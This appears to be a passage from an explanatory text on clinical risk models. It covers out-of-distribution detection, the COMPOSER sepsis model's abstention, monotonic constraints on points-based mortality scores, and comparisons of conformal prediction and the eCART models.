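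The new risk is counting the same problem twice. Cold slows the heart, so part of the 0.8 for her pulse may repeat what her temperature already added. A developer can include a term for the pair, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia model. If that term subtracted 0.6, her estimate would be 19%. But both the curve at 33°C and the pair term would depend on the few cold patients in the training data, and someone reading the curve might not know how few there were.

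Curves built from trees can also jump, and smoother methods would miss the jump. If doctors start treatment when a measurement reaches a round number, the risk may drop just beyond that number because of the treatment, much as treatment lowered the risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. Smoothing the jump away would make the model less accurate under current care, but keeping it would let the model rate these patients as lower risk without showing that the lower risk depends on treatment.

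### Training a network to recognise what it hasn't seen

A network may be most confident about the cases least like its training data, so Hein and colleagues changed how they trained it. Each batch was half real images and half random noise, and the training penalised confidence about the noise. In a stronger version, the software first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised that confidence. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated images with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

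Patient records have no obvious equivalent of noise. Training a network on random combinations of readings would lower its confidence in predictions for impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic pressure exceeds the systolic, but it might not help with the woman from the cold flat, whose readings are possible.

Rashid and colleagues added an extra class that means "unfamiliar" and calculated its score from the squares of the network's internal values. Squares grow faster than the values, so the extra class almost always scores highest on inputs far enough from the training data. They proved this for ReLU networks. An earlier method, which trained on unfamiliar examples but didn't use squares, became less confident as inputs moved away from the training data, then confident again further out.

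The same idea works for a logistic regression. The earlier model that uses only respiratory rate could give an "unfamiliar" class a score of −8 + 0.005 × (rate − 16)², again with invented numbers. At 160 breaths a minute, the probability of that class is almost 100%. At 40 it is only 0.4%, and the model still estimates the risk at 35%. At 4 it is less than 0.1%, and the model still gives a falsely reassuring risk of 1.5%. The squared term flags the typing error but misses the patient who has had too much morphine, because 4 is closer to 16 than 40 is.

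### How COMPOSER abstains

COMPOSER is a deep network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead and can refuse to give an estimate. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained it on 40 routine variables from patients at the University of California San Diego and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Every hour, the software goes through four steps:

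1. It pulls older measurements towards the average, so that yesterday's blood result counts for less than one from the past hour.
2. A small network compresses the patient's record into 40 numbers.
3. The software compares these numbers with two reference sets of training examples, one with sepsis and one without. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
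4. If either share is above 5%, a second network estimates the risk. If neither is, the software labels the patient indeterminate and gives no estimate.

Suppose each reference set has 1,000 examples. If 20 of the sepsis examples and 80 of the others are at least as unusual as the patient, the shares are 2% and 8%, and the patient gets an estimate. If only 30 of the others were at least as unusual, their share would be 3%, and the patient would be indeterminate.

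The comparison uses the pattern of the 40 numbers but not their overall size, so a record with every number ten times as large as a familiar patient's would pass. The developers also chose the reference examples by how much data was missing and how wrong the model's predictions were. An "indeterminate" label can therefore mean that staff have taken too few measurements, not that the patient's physiology is unusual.

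In intensive care, COMPOSER abstained for 25% to 28% of the hours without impending sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours with it. In emergency departments, it abstained for 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%, respectively. Few patients with sepsis lost every useful prediction (the median across the test groups was 1.1%), but those few could well include the most unusual patients.

In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by a plain neural network. The improvement looks smaller on the other published measures. COMPOSER raised false alarms in 9.3% of the hours without sepsis, compared with 33% for the plain network, a fall of 72%. Precision was almost the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. The plain network's precision and its 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour must come from different ways of counting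 alarms. Together they would imply about 0.09 correct alarms per patient-hour, but only 3% of the hours preceded sepsis.

Abstention alone can't explain the fall from 33% to 9.3% either. For that, the plain network would have to have raised a false alarm in nearly every hour that COMPOSER set aside. The first step, which discounts old measurements, probably helped too.

Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with Epic's original sepsis regression, which was then running in San Diego and had no means of abstaining.

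| | AUROC | False alarms per patient-hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, intensive care | 0.953 | 0.029 | 35.5% |
| Epic regression, intensive care | 0.889 | 0.132 | 31.2% |
| COMPOSER, emergency department | 0.940 | 0.047 | 20.8% |
| Epic regression, emergency department | 0.876 | 0.050 | 35.9% |

COMPOSER ranked patients better than the Epic model in both settings, but in the emergency department it raised about as many false alarms and had lower precision. It gave earlier warning there, a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotics order, compared with 0.6 hours for the Epic model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the models also differed in their training labels and inputs, such as the Epic model's use of antibiotic orders.

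### Who looks after the patients set aside

Abstaining avoids a wrong estimate but leaves someone to assess the patient without one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are unusual, and a flag that wrongly sets aside 10% of ordinary patients. The table compares a good flag, which catches 80% of the unusual patients, with a poor one, which catches 15%. The poor flag is realistic because a model's uncertainty estimates often distinguish unfamiliar patients from familiar ones little better than chance.

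| | Good flag | Poor flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual patients set aside | 16 | 3 |
| Ordinary patients set aside | 98 | 98 |
| Unusual patients who still get an estimate | 4 | 17 |
| Staff time at 10 minutes per patient set aside | 19 hours | About 17 hours |

Even with the good flag, only 14% of the patients set aside are unusual. Suppose that half of the unusual patients, 10 people, will deteriorate and that the model would have rated them all low-risk. The good flag prevents false reassurance about 8 of them. But if 5% of ordinary patients deteriorate, the flag also withholds estimates for about 5 ordinary patients who will deteriorate, most of whom the model might have identified. If nobody assesses the 114 patients set aside, the hospital is worse off than with no flag.

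A doctor can't see all 114 patients at once, so the hospital needs a second way to rank them. It could use NEWS2, which put the woman from the cold flat in its top band. The hospital would then use a simple model where it does well and keep the network's better ranking of ordinary patients.

Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one at low risk. They suggest dividing indeterminate patients by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the advice might be, for example, to order more blood tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system in which a language model suggests other diagnoses when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range. This helps with borderline patients, who have a score, but not with indeterminate ones.

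*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of COMPOSER in use. It compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments before the alerts began with 1,152 in the five months afterwards. Mortality was 9.5% with the alerts, while a statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without them. The estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. The share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis care was also 5 percentage points higher than predicted.

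More than half of that estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would have risen. Mortality actually fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers did not randomise patients, and every emergency department in the system used the alerts, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. The study also left out patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

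The result is encouraging for deep networks in practice, but the study compared a whole programme, including months of preparation and staff training, with having no alerts, and it didn't test abstention. The alert appeared only when a patient's score passed the threshold, so indeterminate patients seem to have looked the same to nurses as low-risk patients. If so, the hospital had fewer false alarms but no warning about the patients the model couldn't judge.

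### The same safeguards on simple models

Points-based scores also need monotonic constraints if a computer chooses the points. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that builds such scores from Boston intensive care records. Without constraints, one score gave patients in the deepest coma (a Glasgow Coma Scale total of 3) a lower risk of death than patients with slightly higher totals. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that few training patients had a total of 3. The LSTMs in the constructed coma tests made the same kind of error.

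The researchers noticed the reversal on the scorecard and removed it with a constraint. On patients from the eICU hospitals, constrained scores had AUROCs 0.001 to 0.004 higher than unconstrained ones. The gain is tiny, but correcting the scores of rare patients would hardly change an average over all patients.

Their 15-variable score still has a gap that a doctor might question. It gives no points if a patient's slowest breathing rate in the first day was 9.5 or lower, and 9 points if it was above 17. The researchers had constrained other inputs but not that one. The score also gives more than 20 points to a patient whose temperature never rose above about 35.3°C, enough to raise an estimated risk from about 2% to nearly 20%. The woman from the cold flat would get those points if she stayed that cold all day.

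Abstention doesn't require a network either. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) applied the same rules to three kinds of model. Each rule returns every outcome that remains plausible, so an answer with both outcomes counts as undecided. The table shows the share of undecided answers under two of the rules.

| Model | eICU, first rule | MIMIC-IV, first rule | eICU, stricter rule | MIMIC-IV, stricter rule |
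|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25% | 29% | 67% | 70% |
| Neural network | 50% | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| Boosted trees | 25% | 28% | 64% | 61% |

The regression gave a definite answer about as often as the boosted trees did under the first rule, and more often than the neural network under both rules. These shares don't measure how often each model's definite answers were right. An "undecided" result also doesn't mean that the patient is unlike those in the training data, and neither does an estimate near 50%.

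Withholding doubtful predictions doesn't always help when a model is used on a new group of patients. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity and tested the models on groups of patients left out of training. Removing the least confident predictions sometimes improved results for the remaining patients, depending on whether the model's confidence was still reliable in the new group. PPCA and the six other detectors of its type that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested don't depend on the model's confidence, and a hospital could run them beside NEWS2 as easily as beside a deep network.

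The two versions of eCART allow a rough comparison of a simple and a complex model with the same input limits. eCARTv2 is a logistic regression, while eCARTv5 uses boosted trees, and the researchers cleaned the data for both in the same way. Across 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals, the AUROC was 0.834 for eCARTv5, 0.775 for eCARTv2 and 0.766 for NEWS.

The models ranked differently in different health systems. In one, the trees scored 0.872, NEWS 0.808 and the regression 0.754. In the largest, the regression scored 0.812, slightly ahead of the trees at 0.807, and NEWS scored 0.744. Staff there recorded breathing rates less often, and discarding impossible readings did not fill in the missing ones, so the trees more often lacked the trends they use as inputs.
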